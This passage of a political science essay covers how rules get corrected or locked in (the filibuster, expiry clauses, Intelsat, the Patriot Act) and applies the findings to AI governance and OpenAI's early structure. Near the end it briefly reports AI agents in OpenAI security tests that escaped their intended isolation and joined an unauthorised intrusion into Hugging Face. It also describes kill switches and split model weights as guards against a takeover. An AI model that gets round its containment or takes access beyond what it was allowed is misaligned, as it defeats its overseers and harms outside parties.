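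Political uncertainty helps explain why majorities keep the filibuster. In 2026 President Donald Trump pressed the Republican majority to abolish it for legislation and pass a voter identification bill. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) covered senators who responded by putting their positions in writing. The 60-vote rule survived. In November the Democrats won control of the next Senate, but *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) noted that they will be four seats short of the 60 needed to end debate. The Republicans will therefore soon be able to use the filibuster themselves.

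Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reports that Democrats are now divided over the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen, who wants to end it, lost a leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not committed himself. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists five options for reform and points out that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping one ineffective until 2029. If Democrats abolished the filibuster now, they would wait two years for most of the benefit and might lose their majority first.

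Senators have meanwhile found ways around the rule. They can pass certain budget bills with 51 votes, and they schedule much of their routine work by unanimous agreement. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describes this kind of gradual change, in which people add new rules on top of old ones or put old rules to new uses. An institution can therefore change a great deal without anybody repealing it. But such changes may reduce the pressure to fix the original rule, and the budget procedure encourages senators to squeeze policies into a form meant for taxes and spending.

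### Mistakes that people did correct

The framers of the US Constitution learned from a mistake that was only a few years old. Under the Articles of Confederation, every state had to agree to an amendment. Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty in 1782, and New York blocked another in 1786, while Congress was struggling to pay its debts. Shepsle notes that many delegates in 1787 wanted to end the unanimity requirement without making amendments too easy. The failure was costly and obvious, and they could trace it to a single clause. They avoided another veto by breaking the old rule and letting the new constitution take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it.

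Governments have also learned in monetary policy, where results are easier to monitor than in most of politics and can be compared within a few years. After years of high inflation, New Zealand's parliament gave the central bank more independence in 1989 and made stable prices its main task. The parliament has only one chamber, which made the change easier to pass. Canada, Britain and Sweden adopted inflation targets within the next few years. Inflation was also falling in many countries without targets, so the reform may explain only part of the decline.

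Governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, which a market would struggle to do. Pierson's example is Britain's change to metric measurements, where the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. Britain never finished the change, and its road signs still show miles. Sweden completed its switch to driving on the right, although voters had rejected the idea by a large majority in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved the change in 1963, and drivers switched sides on 3 September 1967, after which none had a reason to go back. Every new car and junction would have made a later switch more expensive.

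Rivalry between states can force reform as well. France crushed the Prussian army in October 1806, and Prussia lost about half its territory the following year. The king's ministers then abolished serfdom, gave towns elected councils and opened the officer corps to commoners. They had seen what a differently organised state could do, and Prussia had no parliament that could block them. Landowners still weakened the reforms, and many peasants had to give up land in return for full ownership of the rest.

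A single deputy in the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed. Reformers understood the damage for decades, but Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to protect the rule because it kept their neighbour weak. The Poles finally abolished it in their constitution of May 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Competition between states destroyed Poland as a whole, even though the Poles had already corrected the faulty rule.

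### When to expect correction

In the successful cases, the harm appeared within a few years, people could connect it to a particular rule, and they often had another country or an earlier arrangement to compare it with. The people who could change the rule also suffered from the failure. New Zealand's ministers faced voters tired of rising prices, and Prussia's king had lost half his kingdom. Senators in the majority, by contrast, are annoyed by the filibuster but expect to need it again.

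Correction also requires that opponents have few chances to block it, or that reformers can go around them, as the framers did in 1787. A crisis can help reformers overcome opponents who have many chances to block a change, but often only partly. In 1917, public fury and the approach of war led the Senate to adopt a rule for ending debate, but using it required a two-thirds vote. Correction is more likely early on, before people have built careers, businesses and other rules around the mistake, unless a government can move everyone at once and the cost of switching is modest.

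People who revise an institution usually adapt it to their own purposes, as Reed did when he changed the House rules to help the majority party. Their corrections therefore may not restore what the founders wanted.

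## Do expiry dates and review clauses help?

Founders who expect to make mistakes can include a way to correct them. The simplest is a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires people to look at the rule again, and the rule stays in force unless they agree on a change.

The philosopher Robert Goodin made a general case for planned revision in *The Theory of Institutional Design*, a 1996 essay collection he edited. Goodin accepted that institutions often arise by accident or from a clash between several people's plans. He therefore argued that reformers should put less effort into designing a perfect institution and more into designing good ways to redesign it. He thought institutions should be revisable, because people are fallible and societies change. He also thought they should be robust, meaning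 that they change when the relevant circumstances do and not whenever somebody powerful wants them to.

These two aims conflict, because a clause that lets people fix a mistake also lets them wreck something that works. The founders Terry Moe describes chose rigid rules because they feared their rivals, while Goodin's advice suits founders who fear their own ignorance more than their rivals.

### What states write into treaties

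Treaties are a good place to see whether founders take this advice, because states sign many of them and publish most of the texts. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states design international institutions deliberately to solve particular problems, and that flexibility is one of the main features they adjust. Some flexible treaties have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend an obligation in an emergency, such as a sudden surge of steel imports. Others open the whole agreement to renegotiation. Commodity agreements, for example, typically expire after five to seven years.

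The three political scientists predicted that states would want more flexibility when they were less sure about future conditions. They expected the same when states disagreed more about how to share the gains, because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. A short-term agreement may therefore be easier to sign. They expected less flexibility when many states took part, since each renegotiation would then take more work.

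Barbara Koremenos had also built a model in which states plan to renegotiate once experience has shown who benefits most. In this model, renegotiation is worth more when states are very unsure how the gains will be divided, and less when so much else is changing that they can't pick out the agreement's own effects. An expiry date therefore helps only if people can learn the agreement's effects before it arrives.

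The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a review clause. For the first thirty years the parties could change the treaty only by unanimous consent. After that, any of the leading members could call a conference that decides by majority. No state has called one since this became possible in 1991. That may be because the treaty is working well, or because its members don't want to reopen their dispute about who owns Antarctica, which the treaty put on hold.

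Eight studies in the same journal issue tested the predictions on cases ranging from prisoners of war to air fares. The organisers, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, reported in their closing article, *Rational Design* (2001), that all five studies that tested the link between uncertainty and flexibility supported it. However, the cases were not a random sample, and the contributors chose which predictions to examine.

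Koremenos's random sample of 149 international agreements is better evidence. In a related 2005 article, Koremenos found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were more uncertain about its effects. There was also flexibility in the human rights agreements, where sceptics had not expected it. About 24 per cent of them had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 per cent of the economic agreements, and their provisions for renegotiation, withdrawal and amendment were also more flexible.

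These findings suggest that founders of treaties often behave as though they know the limits of their foresight. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), drew on Pierson to object that such studies infer intentions from results. If treaties on uncertain subjects tend to have short terms, that may be because negotiators copied the time limit from an earlier text, or because rigid treaties on those subjects collapsed while flexible ones survived. Koremenos and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their predictions would also fit an evolutionary process that favours good designs "even if participants are unwitting beneficiaries".

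They replied that they had written the predictions before the case studies began and that the contributors had specified each state's goals in advance. This is a good answer to the charge of fitting the theory to the facts, but researchers would need records of the negotiations to show why negotiators chose a particular clause. Wendt also objected that the project treated uncertainty as a set of known outcomes with known probabilities, and Koremenos and colleagues accepted this. The objection matters here because the founders of Canada and the drafters of Article 119 apparently never considered the eventual result at all, rather than misjudging its probability.

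The negotiating record of at least one important treaty does show the motive for limiting its term. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a permanent treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Italy and West Germany objected that they could not foresee how giving up such weapons forever might harm them. The final text of 1968 ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons used that decision to win new promises on disarmament, but afterward they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

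Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, also criticized Koremenos and colleagues for studying only institutions that states had negotiated, which leaves out those that a strong state imposed, and for paying little attention to power. Yet six of their eight case studies involved disputes over how to share the gains, where one would expect power to matter most. A renewal date reopens this kind of dispute, and the parties may be much stronger or weaker by then.

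### When an expiry date is worth having

Suppose founders think a rule has a 60 per cent chance of suiting future conditions. It does 1 unit of good a year if it suits them and 1 unit of harm a year if it doesn't. If the founders keep the rule for ten years either way, the expected net benefit is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 units.

Now suppose the rule lapses after two years unless legislators renew it, which they do only if it has suited conditions. The founders can expect 0.4 units from the first two years. They then have a 60 per cent chance of eight more good years, which adds 4.8 units, and a 40 per cent chance that the rule ends and brings nothing more. The total is 5.2 units.

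This assumes that legislators renew every good rule. If opponents can block some renewals, the expiring version is worth less, and its value falls below 2 units once they block more than two-thirds of the good rules. Founders who are more confident can tolerate far fewer blocked renewals.

| Chance that the rule fits | Value if kept for ten years | Value if it expires and all good rules are renewed | Share of good rules blocked at which expiry stops paying |
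|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.2 | 67% |
| 75% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.8 | 11% |

If losing a good rule does as much harm as keeping a bad one, expiry helps as long as it removes more bad rules than good ones. Out of 100 rules that each have a 90 per cent chance of being good, about ten will be bad. Even if expiry removes all ten, it does more harm than good if opponents block the renewal of more than ten of the 90 good ones.

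Legislators may also renew bad rules. If they renew half of them, an expiring rule with a 60 per cent chance of fitting is worth 3.6 units instead of 5.2. If they renew all of them, it is worth 2, the same as a permanent rule. Two years may also be too short to learn whether a rule fits. Even an expiry date in 1877 would not have helped Canada's founders, because provincial hospitals and schools were still cheap then.

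### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites but was losing the wider space race to the Soviet Union. President John F. Kennedy's government wanted a quick success and a system that reached poor countries, where the two powers were competing for influence. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build a global network with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat, the organisation that would own the network.

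Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, describes the bargain in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members' votes depended on how much they expected to use the system, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5 per cent of the votes in addition to the American share, so the Americans needed some European support. COMSAT managed the system.

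In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate definitive ones later. Everyone expected that by then the American lead in technology would have shrunk and the Europeans would be in a stronger position. The American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. They wanted satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, because the lower ones that the telephone company AT&T was developing needed much more expensive ground stations. They got the satellites they wanted, and the network had global coverage by 1969.

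Negotiations on the definitive terms began that year, and the terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979 and made it easier for members to set up regional systems, which the United States had wanted to exclude.

Renewal gave power to the members whose position had improved since 1964. But the interim agreement helped the United States, because it had no expiry date and stayed in force until another replaced it. The members had aimed to have new terms by January 1970, and the United States kept its majority for each year of delay after that.

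Both sides got roughly what they had expected, which is unusual among the institutions in this history. It helped that they had agreed about the future. The United States gave up influence it expected to lose anyway, and it still needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and allow ground stations. Forethought judges that early Intelsat broadly achieved its aims, including American influence in developing countries, although that influence had many other causes.

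### The 2001 authorisation of military force

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised the president to use force against those who had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, and anyone who had harboured them. The White House had asked for authority to pre-empt future terrorism, but legislators refused. They limited the authority to those responsible for the 11 September attacks but set no end date. The Senate approved the authorisation by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against it, warned against starting an open-ended war without an exit strategy.

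Later presidents used the authorisation against "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in its text. They applied it to al-Shabaab in Somalia and, from 2014, to Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it in Syria. According to Congress's researchers, by 2016 presidents had cited the authorisation to justify military and related action in 14 countries.

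A rule without an end date favours whoever is using it. To withdraw an authority it has given the president, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president with the support of 34 senators can keep the authority. If the authority expired every few years, the president would need a majority in both houses to renew it.

In 2017 a House committee backed Lee's proposal to end the authorisation after eight months, but Republican leaders removed it before the full House could vote. Many legislators probably preferred not to vote on the war at all. They kept funding it every year, so if the authorisation had expired they might have renewed it, perhaps in broader terms. An expiry date would at least have made them decide whether to fight Islamic State under a law about the attacks of 2001.

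Congress set such a limit in 1983, when it authorised President Reagan to keep US Marines in Lebanon for 18 months. Reagan withdrew them in early 1984, after a bomb killed 241 American service members, so Congress never had to decide whether to renew the authorisation.

### The Patriot Act

Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. President George W. Bush's administration wanted all the powers to be permanent. Legislators from both parties worried that they were moving too fast and insisted that 16 of the surveillance provisions lapse at the end of 2005. The expiry date made it easier for doubters to vote for the law.

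When the deadline came, a group of senators filibustered to demand stronger protections for civil liberties. Congress passed two short extensions and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, with modest new safeguards. It set new expiry dates for the other two. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators demand business records. A 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group also kept an expiry date. Congress extended all three several times in 2010 and 2011.

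Most legislators did not know what they were renewing. The National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the law that would anger the public, but classification rules prevented him from describing it. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

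At the next deadline, in 2015, the Senate's Republican leader wanted to renew the powers unchanged. Senator Rand Paul delayed the vote until they lapsed. Within two days, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection and renewed the powers until December 2019. A similar bill had failed in 2014, when no deadline was close.

After one more short extension, the powers lapsed in March 2020. Each house passed its own version of a renewal by a large majority. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

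In 2006 the renewal favoured the security agencies, which could argue that they had come to rely on the powers, while secrecy left their critics with little evidence of abuse. In 2015 and 2020 it favoured people who could delay or block a vote. Paul's delay in 2015 helped change a programme that many legislators had come to regret. The lapse in 2020 looks more like the blocked renewals in the worked example, since most members of both houses wanted to keep the powers in some form.

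### The costs of provisional rules

People are less willing to rely on a rule that may soon disappear. The United States has long subsidised wind power with a tax credit that Congress used to grant for only a few years at a time. Congress let the credit expire in the middle of 1999 and at the end of 2001 and 2003. In 2000, 2002 and 2004, developers installed between 73 and 93 per cent less new capacity than they had the year before. Part of the fall occurred because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline, but factories and trained workers stood idle between these rushes.

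In the worked example, a good rule would bring less than 1 unit a year if people doubted that it would last. For a rule with a 90 per cent chance of fitting, an expiry date stops being an advantage once this doubt cuts the yearly benefit by about 9 per cent. For a rule with a 60 per cent chance, it remains an advantage until the benefit has fallen by more than half. Expiry dates therefore suit experimental rules better than rules that serve as promises, which people need to believe will last.

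Founders who want to protect the distant future often try to make their rules harder to change. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* describes two ways to do this. Founders can bind elected politicians with devices like trust funds and constitutional principles, or hand decisions to independent bodies. An expiry date does the opposite, because it returns the decision to politicians who may be about to face an election. Requiring Congress to vote on Roosevelt's pension reserve every two years would hardly have made it safer.

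An institution without an expiry date can still be abolished or weakened. González-Ricoy notes that Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and discontinued the office after one term. Hungary set up a similar office in 2008 and downgraded it in 2012. Both offices could delay government decisions, which gave politicians a reason to get rid of them.

Every renewal also means another round of bargaining, and each member whose consent is necessary can demand something in return. Koremenos and colleagues call this hold-up and expect it to get worse as more states join. In domestic politics, the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect campaign money from the same industries each time a deadline approaches.

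Renewal can also become a habit. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states had similar laws within a few years. The reviews took a lot of time and mostly led to the closure of minor boards. About a dozen states later suspended or repealed their laws.

The habit is strongest when the person who decides on renewal also holds the power. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president continues it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. A president can renew an emergency with a short notice, without a vote. Founders who want an expiry date to restrain an officeholder have to let someone else decide whether to renew the power.

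### An interim arrangement for general AI

Forethought has proposed using the Intelsat model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note includes a draft treaty for a joint project, which would be founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions would require two-thirds.

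The treaty would be explicitly interim. Its members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain why in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. They think the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it would, in practice, be a world government. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from AI. This is Goodin's argument applied to founders who know unusually little about what they are founding.

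The details are tentative. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces these notes, describes most of them as work in progress that the organisation does not plan to take further. Forethought leaves open what would happen if the members missed their deadline. If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States would gain from every delay. It could also cause a delay, because amending the treaty would be a major decision, which its 52 per cent of the votes is enough to block. The members might also disagree about when the five years had begun. The draft provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived.

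A more basic objection is that whoever leads at renewal may no longer need to bargain. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 units, and the leading country could get 60 on its own while its allies could get nothing. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the leader gets 80 and the allies get 20. If the leader could get only 20 alone by renewal, the same split would give it 60 and the allies 40, which resembles what happened at Intelsat. But if the leader could get 98 alone by then, the allies would get only 1.

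Forethought recognised in 2025 that the United States might refuse an Intelsat-style bargain if it expected its dominance to grow. American AI companies currently depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, which gives other countries some bargaining power. Those countries could lose that power if the United States built up its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips to develop AGI.

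The 2026 draft includes measures to keep the allies necessary. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founding members, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of those members. Forethought says these measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

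These measures would make a takeover harder, at least at first. But a government could try to disable the switches on its own territory, or use what its engineers had learned to build a separate system. The project's members would also have to install the measures before any of them had a decisive lead. Forethought itself lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained that lead.

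## What does the argument predict when AI advances fast?

Canada had been a federation for 80 years when Saskatchewan introduced public hospital insurance, so the founders never saw what their rules did to social policy. People who write rules for AI may see the long-run effects within a few years. Whether that makes them better founders depends on how the speed of AI progress affects each of Pierson's premises, which concern copying, time horizons, foresight and later correction.

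### How fast AI is advancing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

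According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

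The pace may change again. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that assessment, estimates how much help the present pace already requires in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers have to do about four to nine times as much work, the square of two to three.

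Good ideas also become harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI, and Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Progress could speed up much further if AI gets better at research quickly enough, but otherwise the pace should fall back. A founder therefore can't safely plan around today's pace either.

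Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how fast AI changes hospitals, armies or job markets, which many rules govern. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places and argues that the expectation of advanced AI may disrupt society before the technology itself does. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, voters or governments that expect AI to upend their lives may act early, so the conditions a rule was written for can change before the technology arrives.

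### Copying and time horizons

Founders in a hurry are probably more likely to copy familiar institutions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) explains why this could go wrong when scientists let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, write and review research. Journals depend on papers taking a lot of effort to write and on reviewers having professional reputations. AI agents can write papers much faster than reviewers can reliably check them, and their operators can copy or replace them. A journal that gives agents the familiar roles of author and reviewer will look respectable but may not work.

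Faster change could make founders care more about long-run effects, because more of those effects would appear during their careers. Suppose a founder has a 75 per cent chance each year of staying in power, and a harm would take ten years to appear at the old pace of change. The founder has a 6 per cent chance of still being in power by then (0.75¹⁰). If change happens twice as fast, the harm appears after five years and the chance rises to 24 per cent (0.75⁵).

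This works for founders whose risk of losing power depends on how much time passes, as an elected politician's mostly does. A company's risk of losing its lead over rivals depends more on how far the technology advances. Suppose the company has a 75 per cent chance of keeping its lead through each year's worth of progress at the old pace. When progress doubles, its yearly chance of staying ahead falls to 56 per cent (0.75²), and its chance of still leading after five years is 6 per cent again. Faster progress therefore brings the harm and the loss of the lead closer by the same amount.

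If this is right, fast progress should lengthen legislators' horizons more than those of company boards. Intense rivalry could shorten a board's horizon if its members think a developer that falls a few months behind will never catch up. Governments may reason the same way about rival governments. Nobody has measured these effects, so their predicted direction is more credible than any estimate of their size.

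### Steering before the effects are known

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

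Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people can easily reverse, and Goodin later gave similar advice about institutions. Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies and Pierson wrote about rules, but the founder of an AI rule faces both difficulties, because the technology and the rule can each become hard to change while people are still finding out what they do.

The delay between writing a rule and applying it makes this worse. Suppose a law takes three years from first draft to taking effect. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, they advance in that time by as much as they used to in 5.7 years. At the ends of METR's confidence interval, the figures are 4.5 and 8.4 years. The drafters would need to forecast nearly twice as much technical change as before to write a rule that fits the technology even on the day it takes effect.

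Well-informed people have misjudged the pace of AI progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Legislators with less time and less access are unlikely to do better without help.

### Could AI forecasters help founders?

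AI might provide some of that help. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasters (bots) with its professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be chance, and it is down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot in the 2026 comparison.

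These questions resolved within months. Founders need to know about effects years away. Forecasters get little practice at predicting those, and nobody can quickly tell who is good at it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI forecasters for the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7 per cent, which took five minutes and cost $8. The other gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster said 5 to 10 per cent.

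The agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because systems built on similar models can share the same mistakes, as Törnberg warns about AI agents in general. The first forecaster also said the goal would be extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". That acceleration is a large part of what a founder would want to forecast.

A founder also has to compare what would happen under different rules. Only one of those forecasts can ever be checked against what happens, since the founder adopts only one rule. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that using forecasts may be harder than producing them, because people making decisions also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. De Neufville suggests that AI could explore many alternatives that a panel of people would be too slow and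 expensive to explore.

Forecasting would help most with effects that appear soon. If AI compresses decades of change into years, more of a rule's effects may appear soon enough to forecast, although conditions would be less familiar to forecasters. Founders also have to believe the predictions they hear, and Poland's communists did not in 1989.

### Faster feedback, slower legislatures

When technology advances faster, mistakes should become visible sooner, which helps people learn from them. But elections, parliamentary sessions and treaty ratifications don't speed up to match. Suppose the harm from a bad law appears after four years of progress at the old pace, and legislators then need three years to change the law. The law lasts seven years. If the pace doubles, the harm appears after two years and the law lasts five. But those five years contain as much progress as ten years did at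 the old pace, so the bad law governs more technological change even though legislators change it sooner.

AI can help officials draft an amendment, but it can't make a reluctant government sign it. AI could be more useful before anyone adopts the rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) proposes testing regulations in computer simulations and treating them as hypotheses to revise. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of AI agents different rules and comparing how the groups behave.

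Törnberg's method suits rules for AI agents because the agents in the experiment can resemble those the rule will govern. Simulations of companies and governments are less convincing, since the modeller has to assume how they will respond to a rule, and founders have often been wrong about that.

There is still little evidence from real AI rules. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, says the rules are too new and the timescales too short for the kind of evaluation possible in universities. Paz therefore borrows lessons from the careers of engineering students. The comparison suggests what to look for, but it doesn't show that AI companies behave like students.

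### Will people rewrite everything anyway?

One might reply that early AI rules matter little, because people will rewrite all of them as the technology changes. If a clause has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five. If faster change leads to ten rewrites in the same period, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse partly accept this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine a century of discoveries and social changes happening in a decade. At that pace, leaders would have had 31 hours to settle the Cuban missile crisis. They think people can leave many problems until more capable AI can help, but they argue that some must be dealt with earlier, especially the risk that a small group will use AI to take power before then.

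The calculation also covers only the wording of a rule, whose effects can last longer. Intelsat's first terms lasted less than a decade, but the Americans used those years to choose the satellites. A short-lived AI rule could similarly help some companies grow, or determine who gets a vote on the next version. Paz argues that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, because dominant companies, infrastructure and routines become hard to dislodge. Technical details such as lists of tests will probably be rewritten constantly, but rules that give somebody power seem less likely to be, because the people who gain it will have a say in the rewriting.

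### Five predictions

The predictions below are all inferences from the argument, since Pierson was not writing about AI. Some stay close to what political scientists and economists have already found, while others depend more on what further effects rapid AI progress might have.

1. First rules will mirror the rivalries of the month in which people wrote them. Knight's work on fights over shares and Pierson's on short horizons both support a link with current conflicts. The claim that a month can make a difference is an inference from the pace of AI. It would be wrong if drafts written during very different disputes came out much the same, or if founders often accepted terms that hurt them in the current contest for the sake of distant benefits. Almost any rule resembles some quarrel of its time, so a fair test has to identify the quarrel before looking at the rule.

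2. Numbers that stand in for danger will come apart from the danger. The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, and Paz expects companies to split up or rebrand AI systems to stay below legal thresholds. Faster progress adds another reason, which is an inference. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because a dangerous model needs that much. If better methods halve the requirement every year, a dangerous model needs only an eighth as much after three years, and the law no longer covers it. If methods improve twice as fast, it needs a sixty-fourth. METR's finding that compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration makes this more likely. It would count against the prediction if nearly all the dangerous models, and few harmless ones, stayed above the original line for years.

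3. Rules that their authors can amend alone will be loosened when they bind, while rules that many parties must agree to change will outlive their fit. A rule binds when it forces its author to do something costly, such as delaying a product. The first half follows from economists' work on time inconsistency, and the second from Pierson's account of veto points. The inference is that fast progress brings on both problems sooner. A developer that accepted a costly delay under its own rule while its rivals went ahead would be evidence against the first half. Governments that quickly agreed to amend an outdated treaty would be evidence against the second. An author may also loosen a rule because it was mistaken, so the test should ask whether the change came just before the rule would have hurt, and whether the author put an equally strong safeguard in its place.

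4. People, and perhaps AI systems, will put arrangements to uses that their authors did not consider. This comes from histories such as those of Article 119 and the 2001 authorisation of military force. That it will happen faster with AI is an inference, as is the idea that AI agents will do some of it themselves. Törnberg describes security tests in July 2026 in which OpenAI meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. The prediction needs a limit, because someone can always find one odd use of a rule. It fails if, after five years, nearly all the important uses of early AI rules were already in the founding documents.

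5. Revision will be quickest where failure is visible and one body is responsible. Pierson's account of learning supports the part about visibility, and cases such as New Zealand's central bank fit both parts. Extending the pattern to AI is an inference from a handful of cases. A single body can act quickly in either direction, so it may remove a safeguard as fast as it repairs one. The prediction would be wrong if slow, hidden harms that several bodies share responsibility for led to changes as quickly as public failures with one obvious owner.

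## Have AI companies' own rules worked out as intended?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the unusual rules they wrote for themselves. Their documents record much of the pressure behind the changes, so their histories test the five predictions fairly directly.

### OpenAI's search for money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. They wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Their more immediate worry was Google, which had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

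OpenAI's founders knew that competing with Google would be expensive. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought a much smaller sum would sound hopeless. According to OpenAI, he eventually gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and discussed setting up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership and control of that company. The others refused, and he left the board in early 2018.

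OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI reportedly loosened the cap a few years later, so that it would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

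### The Microsoft clause

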